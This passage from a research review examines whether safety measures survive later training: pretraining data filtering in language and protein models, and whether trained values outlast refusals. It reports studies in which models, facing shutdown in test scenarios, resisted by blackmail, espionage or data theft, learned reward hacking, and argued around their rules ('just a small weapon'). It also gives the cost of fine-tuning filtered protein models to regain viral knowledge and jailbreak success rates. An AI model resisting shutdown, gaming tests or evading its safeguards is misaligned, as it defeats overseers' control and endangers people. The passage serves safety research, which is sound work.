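DETER looks less impressive on the medical questions, though still useful. Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning the largest models to 16 million tokens. The DETER model remained worse at these questions than the model with filtering alone, but by the end it was level with the token-filtered one. They also pretrained each model only once, and medical knowledge may not behave like knowledge of weapons, which makes up a much smaller share of ordinary text.

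### Reversing filtering in protein models

A protein language model reads a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and learns to fill in hidden letters. Biologists use these models to predict how mutations affect a protein. Developers often release the weights, and some leave viral proteins out of the training data to make misuse harder.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) worked with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute to test this safeguard. They trained models of the widely used ESM-2 design, with 8 million to 3 billion weights, on about 315 billion tokens each. Their strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, and their mildest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans.

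The filters were selective. Error on non-viral proteins stayed within 0.008 of the unfiltered models', while error on viral proteins rose, and rose more in larger models. The largest model's predictions about viral mutations also became less accurate, and their average rank correlation with laboratory measurements fell by 0.124. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral mutations, but 99% as much on non-viral ones. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about three-quarters of the lost accuracy in filling in hidden letters.

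Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins until they matched the unfiltered ones. The table gives the compute this took in exaFLOPs, where one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The width of the ranges depends on how often the team tested the models. The figures for hidden letters come from the viral proteins that were slowest to recover.

| Weights | Filling in hidden letters | Predicting the effects of mutations |
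|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | under 0.04 | under 0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | under 0.15 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.6–1.2 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 4.8–7.1 |

The most expensive case took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, equivalent to 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip, or $47 to $79. Recovery slightly worsened the models' predictions for non-viral proteins, but it improved their predictions for viral proteins far more.

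Recovery took more compute in larger models. A model with 3 billion weights needs about four times as much compute per token as one with 650 million, and it also needed more tokens. Larger models learned faster, but filtering had left them further behind. Rathi and Radford had found the opposite trend in language models, where larger ones needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to recover.

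The institute, known as AISI, called the safeguard effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Studies of other biological models suggest the same. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2, a DNA model whose training data excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and partly restored the missing abilities. But there was no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so nobody knows how much ability the filtering had removed. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, reports that some filtered knowledge was easy to restore and that some had never been fully removed.

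### When missing knowledge is cheap to supply

Filtering can be the most durable safeguard available and still be cheap to reverse. EleutherAI's verdict on it sounds much more favourable than AISI's, but the attack costs behind the two verdicts are similar. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of EleutherAI's 10,000-step fine-tuning runs would cost about $50. The protein models needed up to about 1.4 billion tokens to recover, several times as many as EleutherAI used in its longest attack. EleutherAI's researchers compared filtering with safeguards that fail after a few hundred steps, whereas Maiwald and colleagues asked what an attacker could afford.

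The price of an attack depends heavily on whether the attacker already has the missing data. Viral protein sequences are mostly in public databases, so Maiwald and colleagues reasonably left out the cost of finding them. Hazardous text may be harder to collect. EleutherAI notes that WMDP's developers spent more than $200,000 on their datasets and questions, and suggests that good training data may be a bigger obstacle than compute. Nobody has measured how well an attack would work with a smaller or lower-quality dataset.

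How much the permitted data has taught the model also matters. Viral and non-viral proteins obey the same chemistry, so a model that has learned from billions of tokens of other proteins doesn't start from nothing on viral ones. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the 3-billion-weight filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model in predicting viral mutations. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one stayed behind.

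Transfer of this kind has limits. When the filter removed only some viral families, the models with 650 million weights lost accuracy mostly on those families, so each family's own data evidently mattered. Isolated facts should be even harder to recover from related material, because knowing general biology doesn't tell a model the result of a particular experiment. This may be partly why EleutherAI's models, which were tested on factual questions, resisted retraining for so long.

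Filtering is still stronger than unlearning, which training on harmless text can often undo. To restore what a well-filtered model lacks, an attacker has to find the missing material and train the model on it.

### Is it timing, or what the weights contain?

DETER is evidence against the view that penalising an output makes a change brittle. Its penalty is pure suppression, yet its effect lasted longer than that of filtering, which suppresses nothing. Glarou and Jaggi also compared gradient ascent with six other penalties in their smallest model. Some of these gave the model something to predict instead, such as the guesses of a smaller model or of its own early version. Gradient ascent gave the most resistance for a given loss of general knowledge. This was a single fine-tuning run, and another model's guesses are a poor substitute for a reason or a value. But if suppression failed only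 because it gives the model no replacement for the penalised output, providing one should have helped.

Late timing fits the main comparison better, but earlier suppression was not more durable. Glarou and Jaggi varied when suppression started but kept the number of suppression steps the same. Starting 60% of the way through pretraining gave more resistance than starting at the beginning. Resistance was 3.7 times that of filtering instead of 3.1 at 113 million weights, 6.8 instead of 4.1 at 224 million, and 16.0 instead of 13.5 at 521 million. The early start did less damage to biology in the largest of these models. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a model may have to develop separate representations of medicine and neighbouring subjects before training can suppress medicine without suppressing them too.

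Resistance increases when suppression starts later in pretraining, but nearly disappears when it starts after pretraining has ended. The resistance may come from the ordinary training that continues between the penalties, rather than from starting early. That training lets developers suppress medical knowledge strongly while the model keeps relearning everything else. If so, a finished model might gain similar resistance from a long period of further pretraining mixed with suppression. Glarou and Jaggi did not try this. When they used gradient ascent after pretraining, they only kept the model close to its existing predictions on other text.

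Delay clearly harms filtering. Rathi and Radford found that loss masking worked less well when it began later. This is compatible with DETER's result, because a model learns medicine until masking starts, whereas DETER's filter kept most medical text out from the beginning, regardless of when the penalties began. The learned knowledge causes trouble later, as the inherited-weights explanation predicts.

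Gradient routing, a related technique, also supports that explanation. Developers let a model learn the hazardous material but confine that knowledge to a chosen part of the weights, which they delete after pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi report that a refined version, SGTM, withstands hostile fine-tuning and can do better than filtering when the labels are imperfect. Although the deletion comes late, it lasts because the developers know where the knowledge is.

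Inherited knowledge can't explain all of DETER's resistance, though. The filtered model had read very little medical text, yet it was far easier to teach than the DETER model, so DETER must have slowed learning as well as kept knowledge out. Rosati and colleagues had shown mathematically that what a model contains doesn't determine how fast it learns, and this looks like a practical case. Nobody has yet examined these models' internals to find out what slows them down. In the smallest model, suppression also added resistance when the medical documents stayed in the corpus, though the trade-off with general knowledge was worse. Glarou and Jaggi warn that a larger model might have room to learn the documents despite the penalty.

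These experiments all concern knowledge, but refusal is a behaviour. EleutherAI's researchers tested models that another team had pretrained without toxic and otherwise harmful text. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with anything, which a model can show without special knowledge. Teaching good behaviour early may work better than removing bad examples. Glarou and Jaggi cite experiments by Sam and colleagues in which safety training generally survived later fine-tuning better when it began earlier in pretraining.

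## Do values taught by training outlast refusals?

Taught values also give way when later training rewards the opposite behaviour, sometimes after only a little such training. They last better in areas the later training does not target, though it isn't clear that the values themselves are the reason.

Critics of suppression treat the brittleness of refusals as a reason to teach values instead. If taught values are as easy to undo as refusals, brittleness is no reason to prefer them. There would still be other arguments for teaching values, such as generalisation to new situations. A model that has learned why it shouldn't help with a poisoning may also decline to help with a fraud that nobody put in its training data, while a model that has only learned to refuse questions about poison may not. Much of the evidence for teaching values concerns this kind of generalisation, which is separate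 from resistance to later training, since a value could guide a model well in every new situation and still disappear after fifty steps of fine-tuning.

### Good traits, then bad medical advice

The most encouraging result on resistance comes from Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI. They taught a model fifteen good traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. They had a language model write difficult conversations in twelve fields that called for these traits. In a medical conversation, for example, a good answer might help someone come off a drug safely. These conversations made up 5% of the model's RL data, and the rest was a standard mixture.

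The traits generalised well. The trait-trained model scored higher on 44 of 53 independently built tests than a model given the same amount of RL on the standard mixture alone. The average gain across all 53 was 9 percentage points. When the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant gain on any of ten representative tests, which suggests that the effect depended on rewarding good traits.

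To test resistance, they fine-tuned the trait-trained model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. Narrow training like this can make a model behave badly in unrelated areas too, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The table shows how far the scores fell. A higher score means better behaviour on every test, including the one called Misalignment.

| Test | Subject | Fall in the baseline model | Fall in the trait-trained model |
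|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Health | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | Health | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | General | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment Questions | General | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Model Spec Compliance | General | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The fine-tuning targeted the model's medical advice. On the two medical tests, the trait-trained model lost almost as much as the baseline on one and about 70% as much on the other. On the three general tests, it lost an average of 0.10, compared with 0.36 for the baseline. Trait training mostly limited how far the damage spread. Experiments on refusals usually measure the behaviour that the attack targets, and by that standard trait training gave a modest advantage.

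The experiment also can't show that the traits were responsible, because the baseline was the model before any of this RL rather than the comparison model that had received an equal amount of standard RL. The trait-trained model had therefore had an extra stage of training. Jagadeesh and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and acknowledge that a large amount of RL might entrench good behaviour whatever it rewards.

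A test with prompts did include the matched comparison model. When a prompt told the models to act as a bad medical adviser, the comparison model's average on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt that encouraged careful advice helped both models about equally, so trait training had not simply made the model ignore instructions. But resistance to prompts is weak evidence of resistance to retraining.

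Trait training also made the model refuse more of the requests in the alignment tests, 23.9% compared with 13.2% for the comparison model. Refusals don't explain all of the gains, because the trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only requests that both models answered. But a model with good values will sometimes refuse, so comparing "values" with "refusals" means comparing two ways of producing overlapping behaviour.

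### Rewarding a model for breaking its rules

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, put taught values under more direct pressure. They used character training, which teaches a model to behave as a written constitution describes, then used RL to reward breaking the constitution's rules. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, had found that a trained character withstands adversarial prompts better than one that developers impose through instructions or by altering activations, but they had not compared it with refusal training.

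Khursheed's team worked with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion weights. Each of their three constitutions contained five rules, which told the model to tell the truth, avoid harm, not cheat on evaluations, favour America and prefer six listed cheeses. The last two make it easy to measure how much a model has learned, because the original model has neither preference. The constitutions differed in the reason they gave for following the rules:

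- **Bare rules** gave no reason.
- **Assigned rules** told the model to follow the rules because its constitution assigned them.
- **Value-grounded rules** derived the other four rules from the one about America. The model should avoid harm, for example, because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

The models first trained on synthetic documents about their constitution, then on example answers that followed it. In the final RL stage, a Claude model rewarded answers that followed the constitution. Afterwards, the models almost always chose the listed cheese and the American company. When asked why, the model with assigned rules cited its constitution, while the one with value-grounded rules cited benefits to America.

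On a test that tempts a model to take harmful actions as an autonomous agent, two of the three character-trained models did somewhat worse than the original, and the third did about as well. The training may therefore have instilled the values less firmly than the cheese results suggest.

The first kind of opposing RL rewarded answers to harmful requests that the researchers had reworded as mathematics problems, and penalised answers to the same requests in plain wording. Before training, the original model gave harmful answers to 8% of the reworded requests in a separate test set. After 60 steps it gave them to 82%, compared with 60% for the character-trained models. By 120 steps, the character-trained models had reached about the same rate as the original. When the researchers also kept rewarding answers that followed the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate rose even more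 slowly but still reached 65%.

Even the delay may have had little to do with values. The researchers also trained a model on a constitution without the rule against harm, and it resisted the opposing RL about as well. A more general effect of the extra training must explain at least part of the delay.

The character-trained models retained their rules. In 92% of their harmful answers, the reasoning before the answer included an argument that the rules did not cover the request, for instance because a makeshift knife was "just a small weapon". The figure for the original model was only 34%. Similarly, Cao and colleagues found that models whose refusals had weakened could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. In both cases, something the model had learned remained available but no longer controlled the answer. Reminding the character-trained models of their constitution did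 not bring their rate of harmful answers back down close to its earlier level.

The second kind of opposing RL used programming tasks that the model could pass by cheating, known as reward hacking. The researchers then set coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating or by writing special cases for the tests. The original model's cheating rate on one set of these tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and the character-trained models learned to cheat too. Mixing in further rewards for following the constitution made no difference, even though some were for not gaming a measure. Those rewards came from single questions and answers, and what the models learned from them did not carry over to long programming tasks.

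More of the character survived outside the rewarded behaviour. After the programming RL, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original on short writing tasks with an obvious way to trick the grader. After the first kind of RL, the original model lied more on an honesty test, while the character-trained models lied barely more than before. OpenAI's results were similar, with large losses in the behaviour under attack and smaller losses elsewhere.

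The reason behind the rules made little difference. After the first kind of RL, the three versions had similar rates of harmful answers and of arguing around their rules. After the programming RL, where the researchers left out bare rules, the models with assigned and value-grounded rules did not clearly differ in how much they cheated. If reasons make good behaviour durable, the value-grounded model should have held out longer.

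The experiment is a weak test of that idea, though. It used one model and trained each constitution into it only once, so chance could have hidden a moderate difference. Loyalty to a country is also a strange reason for not hurting people, and pretraining text must contain many better ones. The value-grounded constitution based all its other rules on the preference for America, which RL often eroded even when nothing in the training opposed it, while the cheese preference mostly survived. Rules based on concern for the people who might get hurt could have lasted longer.

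The original model already refused the plain versions of the harmful requests, so the experiment measured how much values helped when added to working refusals. It did not test whether values would outlast refusals if a model had only one or the other.

### Where reasons do help

There is stronger evidence that teaching a model the reasons for its values improves generalisation. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes model spec midtraining, a method developed by Chloe Li's team in the Anthropic Fellows Program. A model spec is a document that describes how a developer wants its model to behave. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and the rest of post-training, in which the model continues to learn from ordinary-looking documents. The team used synthetic memos, reports and blog posts that discussed the spec and explained its values.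 The model then trained on examples of the wanted behaviour.

In a small demonstration, the team fine-tuned two copies of a model on the same statements about which cheeses it liked. Beforehand, one copy had read documents attributing these tastes to pro-American values, and the other had read documents attributing them to affordability. After fine-tuning, the first copy favoured pro-American policy positions, while the second preferred accessible products in fields such as art and fashion. Because the statements were the same, the explanations must have determined how the models generalised from them.

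The main safety test placed models in invented situations where they faced shutdown and could resist by blackmail, espionage or stealing data. Misconduct fell from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B and from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B. Training the models to reason about their rules before answering, but without the midtraining, lowered misconduct only to 14% and 48%, respectively.

Specs that explained the values behind their rules also generalised better than bare lists of rules. Models given only the rules tended to reinterpret them to excuse harmful acts, for example by treating their own deletion as the kind of irreversible event a rule was meant to prevent. Khursheed and colleagues found no such benefit, as their models argued around rules whether or not they were explained. But they measured this after rewarding the models for breaking the rules, while Li's team had not tested its method against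 RL. Explanations might keep a model from arguing around a rule only until training rewards it for breaking the rule.

Kutasov and colleagues also taught values through documents, using texts about Anthropic's constitution for Claude and stories about well-behaved AIs. These reduced blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories were related to blackmail. The researchers then put several versions of a small Claude model through further RL, and the benefits lasted. However, this RL rewarded harmless behaviour, so the result shows only that values can survive training that pushes in the same direction. Kutasov's team explicitly do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

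### Later training that is neutral or hostile

Some values fade even when later training does not oppose them. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports an experiment with a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its earlier reasoning models. One copy trained on about 340 million tokens of stories and articles in which AIs behaved well, another on a similar amount in which they behaved badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three then had the same training in mathematics, programming and reasoning, but none in safety.

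On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies still ranked in the expected order. On more realistic tests of conversation and autonomous work, the difference between the copies trained on good and bad documents mostly disappeared. On one benchmark, the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better than the copy trained on documents about well-behaved AIs. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about misconduct of either kind may make the issue more prominent to a model, which could help it learn good behaviour later.

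The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which argues that tendencies from pretraining may be hard to overwrite because pretraining supplies most of the data and computation. OpenAI trained on the documents after pretraining, so its experiment doesn't show whether teaching values earlier would work better. The stories also gave AIs' reasons for one choice in a particular situation, which is narrower than explaining a whole set of values.

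Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how much conflicting data a midtrained value can withstand. They invented a world of sea trade in which an AI clerk assigns ships' crews to voyages. The clerk could choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter, which sets qualifications and then gives priority to crews with less recent work. They midtrained one version of each model on 190 million tokens of text about clerks who followed the charter, and another on the same amount of text about clerks who minimised cost.

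The researchers then trained both versions on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and minimizing cost led to the same choice, so the examples taught the task but not which motive was right. They tested the largest model on cases where the two motives led to different choices. The version that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the version that had read about cost chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

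They then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) replaced by cases that favoured the opposite motive. The charter version followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the cost version chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time. When asked about the charter in conversation, the charter version still recalled it and endorsed it about as often as before.

This reversal is dramatic, but less strange than the small percentage makes it look. The other 98% of the examples fitted both following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew, so they did not support one over the other. The 2% fitted choosing the cheapest crew but not following the charter, so the fine-tuning data as a whole supported the cheapest crew, and only the midtraining supported the charter. The result shows that midtraining can determine which rule a model follows when later data fit both, but may not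 when those data support the other rule.

The form of the later training mattered too. In another model, Baines's team replaced the example answers with RL on the same ambiguous cases. When the model answered without reasoning first, charter midtraining raised its rate of following the charter by only 8%, compared with 34% after training on examples. A version that reasoned first often considered ideas from the charter, sometimes quoting it verbatim, but still chose the cheapest crew.

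The sea-trade world is fictional, which keeps the experiment clean but removes any help that pretraining might give to real values such as honesty. Baines and colleagues also repeated Li's experiment on misconduct under threat of shutdown, where the values were realistic. They replaced part of the fine-tuning data with answers that violated the spec:

| Share of examples that violate the spec | Misconduct in Qwen2.5-32B with midtraining | Misconduct in Qwen2.5-32B without midtraining |
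|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 44% |
| 2% | 31% | 65% |

Midtraining helped greatly with 2% conflicting examples, and it kept misconduct lower at every share tested. But it did not obviously slow the damage, since the conflicting examples raised misconduct by 25 points with midtraining and by 21 without it. The two increases aren't perfectly comparable, because misconduct was only 67% before any of this training, which left the model without midtraining less room to get worse. Even so, most of the benefit at 2% came from starting with much less misconduct, which is a success of generalisation. With 20% conflicting examples, the midtrained model was back at 67%. Qwen3-32B returned to its original level only when 80% of the examples violated the spec.

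Li's team had reported much more resistance to conflicting examples. Baines's team point out that Li's curve for Qwen2.5 began at about 50% misconduct with no conflicting examples, although Li's main results gave 5% for the same condition. A model that starts at 50% can't get much worse, which would make it look robust. Baines's team measured about 3% in the model Li's team released, in line with the main results.

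In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a similar gap between what models express and how later training changes them. They tried to prevent emergent misalignment from reward hacking by first training models on documents that described reward hacking as acceptable, so that the models would not conclude from their own cheating that they were bad characters. The models did describe reward hacking favourably, but they still became broadly misaligned after RL taught them to cheat. Telling them during RL that cheating was acceptable prevented the misalignment.

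Documents worked predictably when they created a new association, but much less well when they had to override an existing one. Pretraining had apparently already linked cheating with bad character. This fits both the inherited-weights explanation of brittleness and the elasticity account, which holds that models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining. It suggests that a developer who wants durable values should build on associations the model already has. That suggestion is still a guess, because the experiment tested a belief about cheating rather than a moral value.

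### Refusals trained with and without reasons

Refusals can also be taught with reasons, which allows a closer comparison than refusals against a whole character. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three pretrained models, each with 8 to 9 billion weights, in three ways. The first used example answers without reasons. The second used examples with reasoning about safety before the decision. The third used ORPO, a preference method that trains a model to favour a good answer over a bad one, also without reasons. The first two used the same 20,000 prompts, four-fifths of them harmless.

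They then tested the models with two collections of attack prompts and with harmless requests that sound dangerous. Lower figures are better throughout the table.

| Model and training | Attacks that succeed, WildJailbreak | Attacks that succeed, StrongREJECT | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, examples | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, examples with reasons | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
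| Llama-3.1-8B, preferences | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, examples | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, examples with reasons | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, preferences | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, examples | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, examples with reasons | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, preferences | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Adding reasons to the examples helped most on StrongREJECT and made every model refuse fewer harmless requests. On WildJailbreak, it made little difference in Llama and none in Qwen. Models given preference training without reasons mostly resisted attacks even better, by a wide margin on WildJailbreak. The main drawback was that Gemma and Qwen, though not Llama, refused more harmless requests than when trained with reasons. Reasons seem to have improved the models' judgment of which requests were dangerous more than their resistance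 to attacks.

The preference results do not isolate the effect of the training objective, because ORPO needs pairs of answers and the researchers had to build a different dataset of 11,179 prompts for it. A larger share of that dataset may have concerned safety. The comparison between examples with and without reasons is less confounded, although the versions with reasons also had more text to learn from.

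Training with reasons did change how the models represented refusal. At each layer, Nguyen's team measured the gap between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, the same kind of difference that defines the refusal direction. In Llama and Qwen, the gap peaked in particular layers after training without reasons. After training with reasons, it rose gradually through the network without a sharp peak. In all three models, the directions learned from plain examples and from preferences were more similar to each other than to the direction learned with reasons.

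A signal that spreads over many layers might be harder to remove, but not necessarily. The gap shows where the models represent the difference between the prompts, but not which parts cause the refusal. When Nguyen's team swapped activations between prompts to find the causes, a single block in one late layer dominated in the Llama version trained with reasons. Coalson and Hong's experiment is another reason for caution, because models with several refusal directions still failed when those directions depended on one another.

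Nguyen and colleagues did not fine-tune the models afterwards to see which kind of refusal lasted longest, so their results do not show whether reasons make refusals less brittle.

### What a matched comparison would still need

Nguyen's models would be a good starting point because all versions of each began from the same pretrained weights. Researchers could train one copy to refuse without reasons, another to refuse with reasons, and a third on values that imply the same refusals, with no examples of refusing. A fourth copy should receive the same amount of harmless training with no safety content, so that researchers can measure how much of any delay in harmful answers comes from extra training alone. This control is needed because Khursheed's team found that a constitution without the rule against harm delayed harmful answers about as much as one with it.

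The copies should be trained on the same topics, with the same kind and amount of training, and should refuse about equally often before the test begins. Otherwise a copy may look durable only because it started from a better level, as the midtrained Qwen model did. Matching the amount of text is awkward because including reasons makes the training text longer. Researchers could make up the difference with extra bare refusals in one version of the experiment and neutral text in another.

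Researchers should then put every copy through the same later training and measure it repeatedly during that training. In Khursheed's experiment, character training would have appeared to give real protection if tested after 60 steps, but almost none after 120. Training on harmful answers would measure resistance to a direct attack, and training on ordinary instructions would show whether values fade by accident, as refusals often do. A third test could attack one topic, such as medical advice, and measure behaviour on others. Taught values have done best in this third kind of test, but the studies of values did not include a model trained only to refuse. Such a model might also keep most of its refusals outside the topic under attack.

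Finally, an experiment could separate the durability of values from the durability of what the model already knew by testing both a value that is well supported in pretraining text, such as concern for other people, and an invented one. Each version would need several training runs, since most of the differences in these studies are based on a single run.
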